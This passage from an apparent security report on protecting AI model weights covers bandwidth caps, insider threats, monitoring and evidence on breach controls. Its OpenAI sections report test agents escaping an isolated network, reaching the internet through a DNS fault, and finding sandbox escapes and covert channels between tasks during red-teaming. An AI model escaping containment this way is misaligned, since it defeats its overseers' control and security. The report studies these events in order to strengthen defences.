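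Anthropic introduced bandwidth controls in 2025 as part of its standard against non-state attackers. RAND requires the hardware version of these controls at a higher security level. Anthropic described its controls as preliminary and experimental, and did not publish the rate. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, but did not claim that they were already that low. It reported that setting the limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

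### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from an isolated network and broke into Hugging Face, partly through a test environment on another company's cloud platform (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI then redesigned its network controls so that an intruder or an agent would have to compromise more than one system to reach the internet.

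An agent still got out on 20 September. It used a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could have moved more than 1 TB in that time. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

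In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings are a good argument for testing a network boundary by attacking it, since a review of its settings could easily miss such routes.

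OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the arrangement that followed. Each training job runs in a restricted environment inside a virtual machine, and another boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the job automatically. A central control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

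The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they don't include the time needed to notice the problem. The control stops the model from producing output, but it wouldn't necessarily interrupt a human intruder who is copying files. A company worried about theft also needs an equally fast way to cut network connections.

The offline rule covers training and evaluation. 日本時事新聞 reports that once OpenAI's employees start using a new model in their daily work, the model can reach the internet, Slack and the company's source code. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring, and watches in particular for models that send data to unauthorised destinations.

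### Engineering, broken workflows and exceptions

Most of the work of setting up a list of allowed destinations is finding out what each program connects to. Researchers' programs install packages, download datasets, call outside models and send results to dashboards, and often nobody has recorded these connections. A strict list breaks all of these tasks until engineers approve the connection or provide an internal copy of the resource. A cap on outgoing data causes less trouble because downloads can still run at full speed.

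Suppose a developer has 150 regular research jobs, and an engineer needs 12 hours to trace and adapt each one. That takes 1,800 hours and costs $180,000 at $100 an hour. If researchers then make 15 requests a week for new destinations, and each takes 40 minutes of staff time, the requests add $48,000 over 48 working weeks.

Stalled work could easily cost more. If 10,000 idle chips cost $20,000 an hour, as assumed earlier, one blocked connection that stops a training run for nine hours costs as much as adapting all 150 jobs. Engineers can reduce this risk by logging forbidden connections for a few weeks before blocking them.

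OpenAI had no time for that after the July escape. It immediately paused its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, partly because OpenAI also wanted stronger evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That figure covers AI systems that inspect what the models do, and a meter that counts outgoing data needs far less computing power.

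SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's tighter security in 2025 slowed development, but the complaints it describes were about secrecy between project teams, so they aren't evidence of how much the internet restrictions slowed work.

Exceptions to the cap need as much care as the cap itself. An engineer who opens a fast route for one urgent transfer may forget to close it, leaving attackers a way around the cap. Each exception should name an owner, an exact destination, a maximum amount of data and an end date, after which the system closes the route automatically. Approval to copy 2 TB to a new data centre, for example, should cover only a single 2 TB transfer.

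## Controls against insiders

A cap on outgoing data applies to employees as well as to intruders who have hijacked an account. But an employee knows which files matter, can walk into the building and can ask a colleague for a favour without raising suspicion. The controls that help depend on how the employee came to cause harm.

### Which insiders criminals can produce

| Type of insider | Typical case | Can criminals produce one? |
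|---|---|---|
| Careless | Approves a fake login, or describes secret work at a party | Easily, by deception |
| Malicious | Steals out of resentment, or to help a new employer | No, but they can buy from one who volunteers |
| Bribed | Copies data or lends a login for money | Yes, especially among low-paid staff |
| Coerced | Helps because of a threat | Sometimes, but the victim may go to the police |
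| Falsely hired | Takes the job under a false identity, or in order to steal | Yes for remote and contract work, with difficulty for senior research posts |

Lapsus$, a criminal group that broke into several large technology companies in 2021 and 2022, advertised on Telegram for employees willing to sell access. Microsoft, one of its victims, reported that the group offered to pay people who would hand over their credentials and approve the MFA prompt, or install remote-control software on a work computer. A hardware key does little to stop this, because a willing employee can touch it whenever the criminals ask. Allowing only approved programs to run would at least block the remote-control software.

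Getting hired under a false identity takes more patience. In the best-known cases, North Koreans used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs, mainly to earn wages for their government. A criminal group could copy the method, but a new contractor rarely gets access to anything as valuable as model weights.

### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had offered its customer-support agents cash to copy customers' names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents. Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reports that the criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded a $20 million ransom, but Coinbase refused to pay and put the same amount into a reward fund for information leading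 to the criminals' arrest and conviction, according to Security Boulevard's *Coinbase Says Breach May Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty* (2025).

Coinbase's bribed agents worked for overseas vendors, and the breach affected fewer than 1% of the customers who trade in a given month (SecurityInfoWatch, *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost*, 2025). That was still tens of thousands of people (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). Coinbase expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and reimbursements (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025, its chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

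Coinbase executives learned of the scheme on 11 May, when the attackers contacted the company. Its regulatory filing said it had already dismissed some agents whom its monitoring caught opening records without a business reason. The company did not conclude that these cases belonged to one campaign until after the ransom demand. An investigator who finds one employee misusing access should therefore ask who else might have received the same offer.

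Bribes of this kind are cheap. If ten agents each took $5,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $50,000, a twentieth of the $1 million budget RAND gives its OC3 attackers. An AI developer's support agents and data labellers are just as open to bribery, although they can't normally access the weights. An engineer who can access them is harder to bribe. Even if the criminals spent their whole budget on the bribe, an engineer earning $500,000 a year would be risking prison and a career for two years' pay.

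### Screening and identity checks

Screening mainly stops people who get hired under false pretenses, along with some malicious insiders who have a relevant history. A company can compare the applicant's identity document with their face, call former employers on phone numbers it finds independently, and hand over the laptop in person. It should also check that the person who starts work is the one it interviewed. These checks matter most for remote jobs, where colleagues might otherwise never meet the new employee.

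A background check can't detect a bribe offered later. It also does nothing to prevent carelessness, and little to prevent coercion unless the applicant already has a problem that criminals could exploit. A developer should repeat the check when an employee moves into a job with access to the model weights, since the employee may have joined years earlier for a much less sensitive one. For contractors, the developer should either run the checks itself or inspect a sample of the vendor's.

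### Access by role

Limiting access reduces the damage from every type of insider, including insiders nobody has identified. For example, a support centre could let agents see a customer's record only while that customer has an open case, and hide the identity document unless the case requires it.

A daily cap on how many records each agent can open also helps. With a cap of 60, ten bribed agents would need about 83 working days to copy 50,000 records. Without a cap, a single agent might export them in an afternoon. The cap has to leave room for busy days, so it can't stop the theft completely, but it leaves nearly four months for monitoring to detect it.

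For the weights themselves, two-party authorization means the criminals must bribe a second person or have the first one deceive a colleague.

### Monitoring and false alarms

Data-loss prevention software looks for sensitive files being moved to a personal account, a USB stick or an outside website. It is good at stopping careless employees, who may only need an on-screen warning, and can also catch malicious ones. In 2024, the Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that a Google engineer had moved AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

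Behaviour analytics compares each person's activity with their own past activity and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. It works best against an honest employee who is later bribed or coerced, because their behaviour may change. It is weaker against someone who got the job under false pretences and has collected documents since the first week, because there is no honest period to compare with.

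Both kinds of software work less well because real offenders are rare. As an invented example, suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Everyone else | About 50 | About 4,945 | 4,995 |

Even with a detector this impressively accurate, only about one flagged person in twelve would be malicious. If the company had one malicious employee rather than five, the figure would fall to about one in 57.

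If the company runs the detector every month, it produces about 600 false alarms a year. If these were spread randomly among employees, about 11% of honest employees would trigger at least one. But the same people would probably trigger it repeatedly, because they work at night or have unusual jobs.

An alarm therefore justifies a short, private look at the records, but not a suspension or an accusation. If this second check keeps 90% of the malicious cases and clears 95% of the innocent ones, the company is left with about four malicious employees and two or three innocent ones, a reasonable list for a full investigation. This works only if the second check uses different evidence from the alarm, because an innocent night worker would fail two checks that are both based on late-night downloads.

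Companies can also monitor fewer people. If the detector covers only the 100 employees with access to the weights, it produces one false alarm per run instead of 50. The proportion of alarms that are false stays the same unless malicious staff are more common in that group, but investigators have time to look into each alarm properly.

### Reporting channels

A person who receives an offer from criminals can report it before any data leaves the company. Reporting is also one of the few controls that help against coercion, provided the company makes clear that it will protect people who come forward, even after they have handed something over.

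Recruiters risk being reported each time they approach an agent. If a group contacts 20 agents to find one who accepts, and each of the other 19 has a 20% chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report is 98.6%. If each has only a 5% chance, it is still 62%. A company can raise these odds by telling support staff what an approach looks like and paying for genuine reports. A $5,000 payment would match the hypothetical bribe and be tiny compared with Coinbase's costs.

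Public advertisements like those from Lapsus$ avoid much of this risk, because interested employees make the first contact. Security staff can watch for their company's name in these advertisements, but they won't see the private replies.

### The last day

Departure controls stop former employees from using their old access and criminals from using accounts that nobody watches. When an employee leaves, the company should close their SSO account, end open sessions, collect devices and replace any shared keys they knew. It should also review their recent downloads, since someone who plans to take documents to a new job usually copies them before resigning.

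When employees leave, their accounts outside SSO are easy to miss. If 500 people leave in a year, each with ten such accounts, and the company overlooks 2% of those accounts, 100 stay open. When the company dismisses someone, it should cut off their access during the meeting. When a contractor leaves, the vendor has to report it the same day.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to RAND's list of attack vectors. Their experts rated attacks through former employees as feasible even for amateurs. Their benchmark against professional hackers (OC2) includes departure procedures, security training and protection for whistleblowers, so it introduces some defences against insiders at a lower security level than RAND's 2024 benchmarks did.

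### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company reported it to the FBI, which arrested an engineer on 9 October. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the room regularly hosts discussions of research, product plans and dealings with governments.

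According to the criminal complaint, the engineer had no authority to enter the room, but cameras recorded him near it about six times in September. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the new camera filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and executives' locations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

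He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)). Prosecutors say his personal computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, some of which included discussion of possible trade secrets. His lawyer argues that prosecutors have found no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

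OpenAI believes the device was installed around 28 September, which would mean staff found it within two days. But prosecutors say the recordings on the computer were made throughout September. If so, the recording went on for weeks.

Locking the door and putting a camera inside the room would have been cheap precautions. RAND's 2026 benchmark against organised criminals and insiders calls for hardened device ports, which could have included those on the television. But it leaves radio monitoring and a ban on outside devices in secure research areas to the next level, which is meant to defend against leading state groups. The alleged method needed only a small recorder and a way into the room, so a developer should search its most sensitive meeting rooms well before aiming for that level.

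### Why large files are easier to guard than ideas

With a cap of 10 megabits per second on outgoing data, sending out a copy of the weights takes almost two days, even if the copy has been shrunk to a tenth of its size. Sending out a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method takes about a fortieth of a second. No useful cap can keep that description from leaving the network, and an employee who remembers the method can take it without using the network.

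A company can also keep weights off laptops, but research ideas have to be in code, documents and conversations for anyone to work on them. Six of the 44 attack vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list are new, and these mostly concern people and what others can see or hear. They include getting information from staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and surveillance from inside the building.

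Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing research so that each person learns only what their project needs. This is an informal habit at the level meant to stop professional hackers. At the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, it becomes a formal system with a list of who may enter each compartment, separate confidentiality agreements and software that enforces the boundaries. An internal coding assistant can undermine this if it can read every project and answers questions from anyone, so it needs the same access limits as the person using it.

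Dividing research into compartments limits what one bribed researcher can sell, but it also stops honest researchers from combining ideas across projects. Some ideas are valuable for only a few weeks before others discover them, so a developer can reserve strict secrecy for those that are likely to take others longer to discover.

The framework relies on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. They agreed that insiders and human intelligence were among the main risks. Their judgements are a reasonable guide to what deserves attention but don't measure how often researchers leak ideas or how many leaks compartmentalisation prevents.

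### What surveys and known cases can tell us

The Ponemon Institute's 2025 survey put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days and the average annual cost of such incidents at $17.4 million per organisation. DTEX, which sells insider monitoring, paid for it. The survey covered only organisations that had had a serious insider incident, so it can't show how common such incidents are or what an average company loses to them. It also counted outsiders who stole an employee's login, whom this report treats as intruders.

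Public cases are a skewed sample. The Coinbase case became public after the criminals demanded money, and the Google and OpenAI cases after prosecutors brought charges. An insider who quietly sells a document may never appear in the sample. It also mixes state recruitment with crime. In the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two Twitter employees passed information about users, including dissidents, to Saudi officials. The controls against a bribe are similar whoever pays it, but a state can offer more money and wait longer.

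None of these sources compares similar companies with and without a given control, so the case for each control depends mainly on how known insiders operated.

### Objections

**Privacy.** Close monitoring can expose employees' health, relationships and union activity. A company can reduce this by watching access to sensitive files instead of reading messages, and by hiding names until a second check supports the alarm. AI developers face an extra problem because employees and their families may use the company's own chatbot. The complaint against the OpenAI engineer cites prompts from his spouse's chatbot account. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the complaint doesn't name the chatbot. A developer needs a written rule, reviewed by outside lawyers, on when its investigators may search the chatbot accounts of employees and their families.

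**Morale.** Employees who expect to be suspected may share less or leave. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about measures that harm productivity and culture, though most on both sides accepted that strong security is needed and that it has these drawbacks. Telling staff what the company monitors, and how many alarms turn out to be false, should reduce resentment but probably won't eliminate it.

**Whistleblowing.** An employee collecting evidence of wrongdoing can look just like a thief, since both copy documents unrelated to their normal work. Fear of detection could silence whistleblowers without stopping thieves. The security team should therefore not control the reporting channel, and investigators should need a lawyer's approval before examining an employee's contact with regulators, journalists or legal advisers. A dishonest employee could exploit these protections, but removing them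 would give managers a way to find their critics.

Officials presented the arrest of a Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case as a matter of national security, but at the bail hearing on 24 November the judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). Prosecutors had pointed to flights paid for by the Saudi government. That is evidence about one person's circumstances and gives no reason for suspecting other Saudi employees.

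Nationality is also a poor filter. Suppose 500 employees in the 5,000-person company come from one country and are five times as likely as the others to be malicious, a deliberately extreme assumption. More than 99% of those 500 are still innocent, and about three of the company's five malicious employees come from elsewhere. A better rule would require all employees to disclose outside jobs, investments and payments from governments or competitors. It would cover the hidden company ties alleged in the Google case without singling anyone out by nationality.

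### What the controls cost

If the same company hires 1,000 people a year and loses 500, screening the new hires at $300 each costs $300,000, and two hours of work on each departure at $100 an hour costs $100,000.

Investigating 600 false alarms for 20 hours each would cost $1.2 million. If a one-hour check of each alarm clears 95% of them, the total falls to about $120,000. The check also spares hundreds of employees a needless investigation. These figures exclude software and the time researchers lose to compartments, which could easily cost more than everything else.

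## Comparative evidence on which controls reduce breaches

An AI developer that can't introduce every control at once needs to know which ones matter most. Insurers and researchers have tried to find out by comparing companies' controls with the incidents they suffer. Companies that expose fewer systems, enforce secure settings and patch quickly consistently have fewer incidents. The comparisons are a much less reliable guide to how many incidents each control prevents, and they provide little evidence about the theft of model weights.

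### Marsh McLennan's ranking

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched customers' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents that customers reported but that caused no insured loss. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

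| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central control of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A monitoring team with set alert thresholds | 2.19 | 88% |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
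| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| A target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The top result is weaker than it looks because only 4% of companies lacked the control. If the study's overall incident rate of 9.6% applies, the ratio implies that about 45% of those companies had an incident, compared with 8% of the others. Marsh McLennan doesn't say how many companies it studied. If there were 500, the result would depend on about nine incidents at 20 companies. A company that lacks such a common control probably lacks many other controls too.

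Patching high-severity flaws quickly has a higher ratio than patching critical ones quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. Companies that fix high-severity flaws within a week presumably fix critical ones just as fast, so the higher ratio reflects both habits and probably general carefulness.

MFA did surprisingly badly. The ratio was 1.25 for companies that required it for remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Taken literally, the last two figures mean that companies that required MFA in those two places had more incidents. But companies that required it in all three places had a ratio of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA has a strong effect only when a company uses it everywhere.

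An invented example shows why gaps in MFA coverage could matter. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year. The chance of at least one takeover is 63%. If MFA stops 99% of takeovers and covers 900 accounts, the chance falls to 10%, but it returns to 63% if attackers redirect all their effort to the 100 unprotected accounts. Covering all 1,000 accounts lowers it to 1%. MFA also doesn't prevent incidents that start with a software flaw, which is another reason its effect on a whole company is smaller than its effect on one account.

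### The 2025 follow-up

By the time Marsh McLennan updated its study, most companies had the basic controls. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that 91% of companies used endpoint detection (software that looks for malicious activity on each computer), up from 82%, and nearly all used MFA. Marsh McLennan therefore looked more closely at how thoroughly companies used each control.

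Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives three effect sizes:

- Each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach.
- Phishing-resistant MFA went with a 9% lower likelihood than other MFA.
- Regular exercises in responding to a breach went with a 13% lower likelihood of a serious incident.

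If the reductions from each step in endpoint coverage compound, full coverage is associated with about a third fewer breaches than no coverage. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports even better results for companies that let the software block attacks, and better results from automated patching.

These figures make the ranking look more stable than it is. Computer Weekly reported that response planning came fourth, behind endpoint detection, monitoring and training. Marsh McLennan's website now lists it fifth, with hardening first. A difference of one or two places is therefore not a sound basis for deciding how to budget for controls.

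### Other insurers and academic studies

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia. The number of systems a company exposes was the best predictor of incidents, followed by the speed of patching. The insurer Coalition found that customers using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. Customers with even one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make one.

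The studies agree, but they are less independent than they look, since at least three of the 18 involved Marsh. Company size also complicates the comparison. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. A study that doesn't adjust for size can therefore make small companies look more secure than they are.

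Many of the industry studies come from companies that sell security products or insurance. Their strongest results are for routine maintenance, which is hard to sell, so those results are less likely to reflect commercial bias.

### Cyber Essentials in the UK

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic controls in place: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and software updates. *The Benefits of Certification*, published by IASME, which runs the scheme, lists fees from £320 for organisations with fewer than ten employees to £600 for those with 250 or more. One certifier, Forensic Control (2026), charges from £1,350 for a version with a technical audit. These prices exclude VAT and the work needed to meet the standard.

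Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to 2022 data cited in the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2026, the UK government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* gave the figure as 92%, "proving it works", but did not explain how it was calculated.

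Neither figure proves that. Certification includes automatic insurance for UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million. Some of these organisations may never have wanted the policy and may forget to claim on it, while companies that choose to buy insurance may do so because they expect to need it. If the comparison mixes these groups, it exaggerates the benefit. If the 92% compares total claims rather than claims per organisation, it is even weaker evidence, because few UK companies have the certificate.

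The government's evaluation did not try to measure any effect on successful attacks, because attacks are too infrequent at any one organisation and victims may not disclose them. Instead, it reports opinions from a survey of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate.

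The evaluation also cites research showing that the controls deal with 99% of internet-based flaws. That research assessed the controls on paper against a random sample of known flaws, whereas criminals choose the flaws that work best for them.

The most common main reason users gave for first getting certified was that government contracts required it (35%). These companies didn't choose the scheme because they were unusually careful, so comparing their claims before and after certification with those of similar companies would give a fairer estimate of the scheme's effect. Even a good result would have limited value for an AI developer, because DSIT says the scheme doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks.

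### What stopped Lapsus$

Evidence on targeted attacks comes from the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in the UK and Brazil, and some were teenagers. The group was about the same size as the OC3 team RAND describes, but less experienced. Lapsus$ broke into dozens of companies and government agencies, mostly with widely available tools and without new zero-days.

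Login codes sent by text message or phone call repeatedly failed to keep the attackers out. The attackers got a phone company to move an employee's number to a SIM card they controlled, a technique called SIM swapping, and then received the codes themselves. They also bought stolen logins and got in through outsourcing companies, which some victims had left out of their security planning.

Some attacks failed. The board found that companies were "especially resilient" if they used MFA based on an app or physical token, or could quickly detect suspicious account activity. Companies that followed an established response plan suffered less damage. The companies that responded most effectively also had a separate communication channel, so the intruders couldn't read their discussions of the response.

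App-based MFA succeeded partly because Lapsus$ used SIM swaps, which capture codes sent by text message but not codes generated by an app. A relay phishing kit can capture both, so the board recommends phishing-resistant FIDO2 logins.

The board spoke to or received written answers from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, including victims, and used about 130 public sources. It had no power to compel evidence, and some victims refused to take part. Companies that were proud of their response were probably more willing to talk, which may make response planning look more effective than it is. The findings describe patterns across cases and don't give a success rate for each control. They are still more relevant to an AI developer than most claims data, because the attackers chose their targets and kept trying.

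### Trials of phishing training

Phishing training is one of the few security controls that researchers have tested in randomised trials. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues), which a UC San Diego team presented in May 2025, describes one of the largest, covering 19,789 employees of the university's health system. The health system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, and everyone received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the training groups who clicked the link saw a lesson, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

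Trained employees clicked less often, but the average difference was just 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for a message about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

Averaged across the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group and 12% of the training groups clicked. If a criminal sends such an email to 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks falls only from about 95% to 92%.

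The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The annual security course showed no benefit, as employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

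Earlier trials were no more encouraging. In a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, the trained group did worse than the control group. A smaller follow-up found that training helped slightly, but an email warning people of the consequences of failing worked just as well. Another team's trial found no significant difference.

These trials measured clicks rather than stolen passwords or break-ins. Ho and colleagues also did not measure how quickly employees reported suspicious messages, though quick reporting helped Cloudflare in 2022. Training may still be worthwhile if it teaches employees to report attacks, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to stop them from clicking.

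### How breach data mislead

Careful companies adopt many controls at once, which makes each control look more effective than it is. One study in the 2024 review found that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA can't restore locked files, so the companies that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

The phishing trials give a rough idea of how large this bias can be. Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.76 for phishing tests implies 43% fewer incidents, but training reduced clicks by only about 12% in the San Diego trial. Since many incidents don't start with a phishing email, the effect of training on all incidents should be even smaller. Most of the 43% therefore probably comes from other differences between the companies.

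The bias can also make controls look less effective than they are. Banks invest heavily in security but attract so many attacks that their controls may look useless. A company that adds a control after a break-in may also appear in the data as having had it beforehand.

False answers usually make a control look less effective than it is. Suppose a control halves a company's yearly risk of a breach from 10% to 5%, but a fifth of the companies that claim to have it don't. The risk among companies that answered "yes" is then 6%, so the measured ratio of risk without the control to risk with it falls from 2 to 1.67. Companies have a motive to give false answers because insurers use the questionnaires to decide whom to cover and at what price.

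Undetected breaches mostly distort the results for monitoring. A company that watches its network closely finds more intrusions, so monitoring looks less useful than it is. Ransomware victims know they were attacked, but if a thief quietly copies an AI developer's model weights, the theft may never appear in the data.

Some controls protect a company partly by sending criminals to easier victims. This benefit shrinks as other companies adopt similar controls. It is also small against an attacker who wants one particular developer's model, so claims data overstate how well such controls would work against that attacker.

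Finally, insurers study the incidents they pay for, such as ransomware. None of the results above cover two-party approval for access to model weights or caps on outgoing data. A ranking based on insurance claims will therefore undervalue controls that mainly prevent the theft of very large files.

The table combines these comparisons with the evidence on individual controls from earlier sections. The evidence ratings are judgements, and the company-level effects are correlations that probably overstate what most controls achieve.

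| Control | Strength of evidence | Size of effect | Attackers it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Strong on how it works, moderate in practice | Near-complete against fake login pages; 9% fewer breaches than other MFA | Commodity and mid-tier phishers |
| Ordinary MFA on every account | Strong for single accounts, weak for whole companies | About 99% fewer account takeovers; 31% fewer company incidents | Commodity attackers |
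| Fewer exposed systems and enforced secure settings | Moderate; several studies agree | Large, but the ratio of 5.58 is unreliable | Commodity attackers, some mid-tier |
| Fast patching | Moderate; several studies agree | Ratios of about 1.3 to 2.2 | Commodity attackers using known flaws |
| Limits on administrator rights | Weak; mainly one comparison | Ratio of 2.92 | Commodity attackers; slows mid-tier ones |
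| Endpoint detection on all computers | Weak to moderate | About a third fewer breaches than with none | Commodity attackers, some mid-tier |
| Rehearsed incident response | Weak to moderate; claims data and the Lapsus$ review | 13% fewer serious incidents | Limits damage from both |
| Cyber Essentials package | Weak | 80–92% fewer claims, with no adjustment for other differences | Commodity attackers |
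| Phishing training | Strong; randomised trials | 1.7 points fewer clicks | Few of either kind |
| Two-party approval and caps on outgoing data | No comparison between companies | Unknown | Mid-tier attackers, including some insiders |

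## What baseline security costs a fast-growing AI lab

Most of the controls in the earlier sections are cheap for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The specialists who run them cost much more, and a control that leaves computers idle can cost more still. The full cost to a lab includes tools and services, security staff, and the time everyone else loses, though that lost time doesn't appear in a security budget.

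### What other companies spend

IANS, an American research and advisory firm, surveys chief information security officers (CISOs) every year with the recruiter Artico Search. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) covers 587 CISOs, whose companies spent an average of 10.9% of their IT budgets, or 0.69% of revenue, on security. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) gives a lower share of IT budgets, about 7%, up from about 2% a decade earlier.

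A third survey, a 2026 benchmark by IANS and RH-ISAC, an information-sharing body for retail and hospitality, gives ratios that don't agree with each other. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security took 5.8% of IT budgets and 0.75% of revenue. The same companies spent 3.9% of revenue on IT, which would make security about 19% of the IT budget rather than 5.8%. The averages may come from different groups of respondents. According to RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk*, the sample was just over 200 CISOs in retail and hospitality, whose businesses are very different from an AI lab.

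The respondents report their own figures, and IANS and Artico both do business with security chiefs, who tend to want bigger budgets. The averages also combine companies of very different sizes. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that IANS found budgets of about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less, and more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. That is about 1% of revenue at the $100 million threshold and 0.3% at the $10 billion threshold.

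In a 2026 survey of 500 American security executives (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*), the average security budget rose 5%, but the median didn't rise. *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) gives the average rise at venture-backed companies as 14%. Staff took 37% of the average budget and software 35%.

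By these figures, a large company with a $30 million security budget spends about $11 million of it on security staff, roughly enough for 55 people at an assumed $200,000 each. If the company has 20,000 employees, that is about one security specialist for every 360 people.

### A budget for 4,000 people

Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees and 200 of them work in security. That share, one in twenty, is high by the standards of ordinary companies. The jobs costed in earlier sections, such as replacing permanent keys and reviewing vendors, add up to only about $2 million, or a year's work for about a dozen people. Watching the alarms around the clock takes five or six people per post, so ten posts need about 55. Most of the remaining security staff would build and maintain systems that a lab can't buy ready-made, such as copy-resistant interfaces to the weights.

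Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale offers a check on what security engineers might cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026 and about 5,300 employees at the end of September. That works out to about $1.2 million per employee a year, which is probably an underestimate because the company was still growing between June and September. The average includes highly paid researchers and probably share awards, so security engineers may cost less.

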